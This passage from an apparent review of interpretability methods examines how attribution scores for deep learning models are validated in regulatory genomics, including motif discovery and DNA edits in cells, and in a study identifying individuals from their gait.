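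Suppose a model adds 0.1 to its output for every G or C and 3 for a motif. A sequence with 60 Gs and Cs and one motif gets 9. If the baseline is a blank sequence with an output of zero, the attribution scores add up to 9. With shuffled sequences that lack the motif as the baseline, they add up to 3, because the shuffled sequences contain just as many Gs and Cs. The shuffled baseline is better for finding motifs, but it hides the overall effect of the sequence's composition.

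Correlated inputs are another problem. Nearby genetic variants are often inherited together, so a model may rely on one that merely accompanies the variant with the biological effect. The review *Transformer models in genomics* warns that gradient-based scores are sensitive to both the baseline and these correlations. It considers in silico mutagenesis closer to a real experiment. This method changes each base in the model's input and records the new prediction. Testing all three alternatives at every position of a 1,000-base sequence takes 3,000 predictions, so applying the method to a whole genome takes a lot of computation.

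### Checking the motifs

Agreement with known motifs is useful evidence, but researchers sometimes use that agreement to select the motifs. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* identified motifs by hand, partly by their similarity to known ones, so that similarity does not independently confirm them. It also required a clear trace of protein binding in the experimental data, which is a better check.

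*JASPAR 2026* added motifs derived from attributions to its reference database. It trained BPNet models on human binding data, used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to derive motifs for 240 transcription factors, and required separate laboratory evidence to support them. Without that requirement, anyone who checked their own attribution-derived motifs against this collection would only be comparing one set of attributions with another.

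Individual sites are harder to confirm than general motifs. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared DeepLIFT with Sharpr, another way of scoring bases from the same experiment, at about 328,000 possible motif sites. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.43. At least one method found a significant signal at 51,730 sites, but both did at only 10,556. That overlap is four times what would be expected by chance, but only one of the methods found a significant signal at the other 80% or so of these sites.

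### Predictions confirmed in cells

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the DNA. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (Weilert, Brennan et al., 2026) trained ChromBPNet on mouse embryonic stem cells and used DeepSHAP and TF-MoDISco to find weak motifs, which are hard to distinguish from chance matches because they differ from the usual pattern.

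Most of the sites they checked showed binding by the expected proteins, although the model had never seen the binding data. They also searched the same regions for sequences that resembled the motif for the proteins Oct4 and Sox2. Even the 5,000 best matches found only by this simpler search showed almost no specific binding, so attribution had clearly added information.

They then edited the DNA of living cells. At one site, changing two bases in a weak motif significantly reduced accessibility, as the model predicted. Another site had two identical Sox2 motifs, and the model predicted that the one closer to other motifs would matter more. Disrupting that motif reduced accessibility more than threefold, while disrupting the other had only a small effect. The effect sizes differed slightly from the predictions.

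The second result is especially convincing because a search for matching sequences could not have distinguished the two motifs. The attribution method, DeepSHAP, helped locate the motifs, but the prediction about their importance came from mutating each one in the model, which is a form of ablation. These edits also covered only two regions of the genome.

Other studies have used similar models to choose what to edit. In *Sensitive, direct detection of non-coding off-target base editor unwinding and editing*, attribution narrowed a 150-base region of human immune-cell DNA to four strong motifs covering 27 bases, whereas JASPAR listed at least 13 motifs covering 110 bases. *Retracing and rewriting the evolutionary trajectories of mammalian developmental enhancers* used ChromBPNet's gradients to propose changes to five stretches of regulatory DNA, then synthesised the altered sequences and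 measured their activity. The model predicted steady changes in both directions, but in the experiments, increases and decreases in activity were not symmetrical.

Genomics is well suited to attribution because the inputs are possible causes that a scientist can change. Chromatin accessibility doesn't change the DNA sequence, so the direction of the effect is rarely in doubt, and editing DNA in a cell closely matches editing the model's input. Tests in the model alone are weaker evidence than edits in cells. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* examined 138 pairs of motifs in models of 189 cell types. This shows what the models had learned, but experiments are still needed to test whether it holds in the cells.

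### What makes a person's walk unique?

The best-known study in biomechanics has no comparable experiment. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) recorded 57 healthy people walking ten metres, 20 times each. Force plates measured the force of their feet on the ground, and cameras tracked their joints. The study trained models to identify each person and used LRP to find the parts of the step that distinguished them.

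LRP highlighted the extension of the ankle late in the step for one participant, and sideways forces or the swing of the leg for others. Horst and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use such individual signatures to diagnose patients and adapt their treatment, for example with insoles. But the participants had no walking problems, and the study didn't test any treatment.

The models were accurate. A linear support vector machine, one of the simplest tested, identified everyone correctly from the ground forces, and the two convolutional networks reached 99.1% and 99.2%. The evidence for the explanations is that most models highlighted similar features and that each person's attribution scores were consistent across walks. Three of LRP's developers took part in the study.

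Consistency across models can't rule out a suppressor. Walking speed affects the forces in a step, so a model might use one part of the force curve to estimate speed and correct another part for it. Every accurate model could benefit from the same correction, and LRP would then highlight the part used to estimate speed, even if that part was not distinctive.

The recordings also came from a single session per person. The researchers calculated joint angles from markers attached to the skin, and small differences in where they placed the markers could help a model recognise someone. The ground force measurements don't depend on markers, but they may still reflect how a person walked that day. Recording everyone again on another day, with the markers reattached, would show whether the highlighted features belong to the person or to the session. To test whether a feature is useful for treatment,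 researchers would have to change it in patients and measure whether their walking improves.
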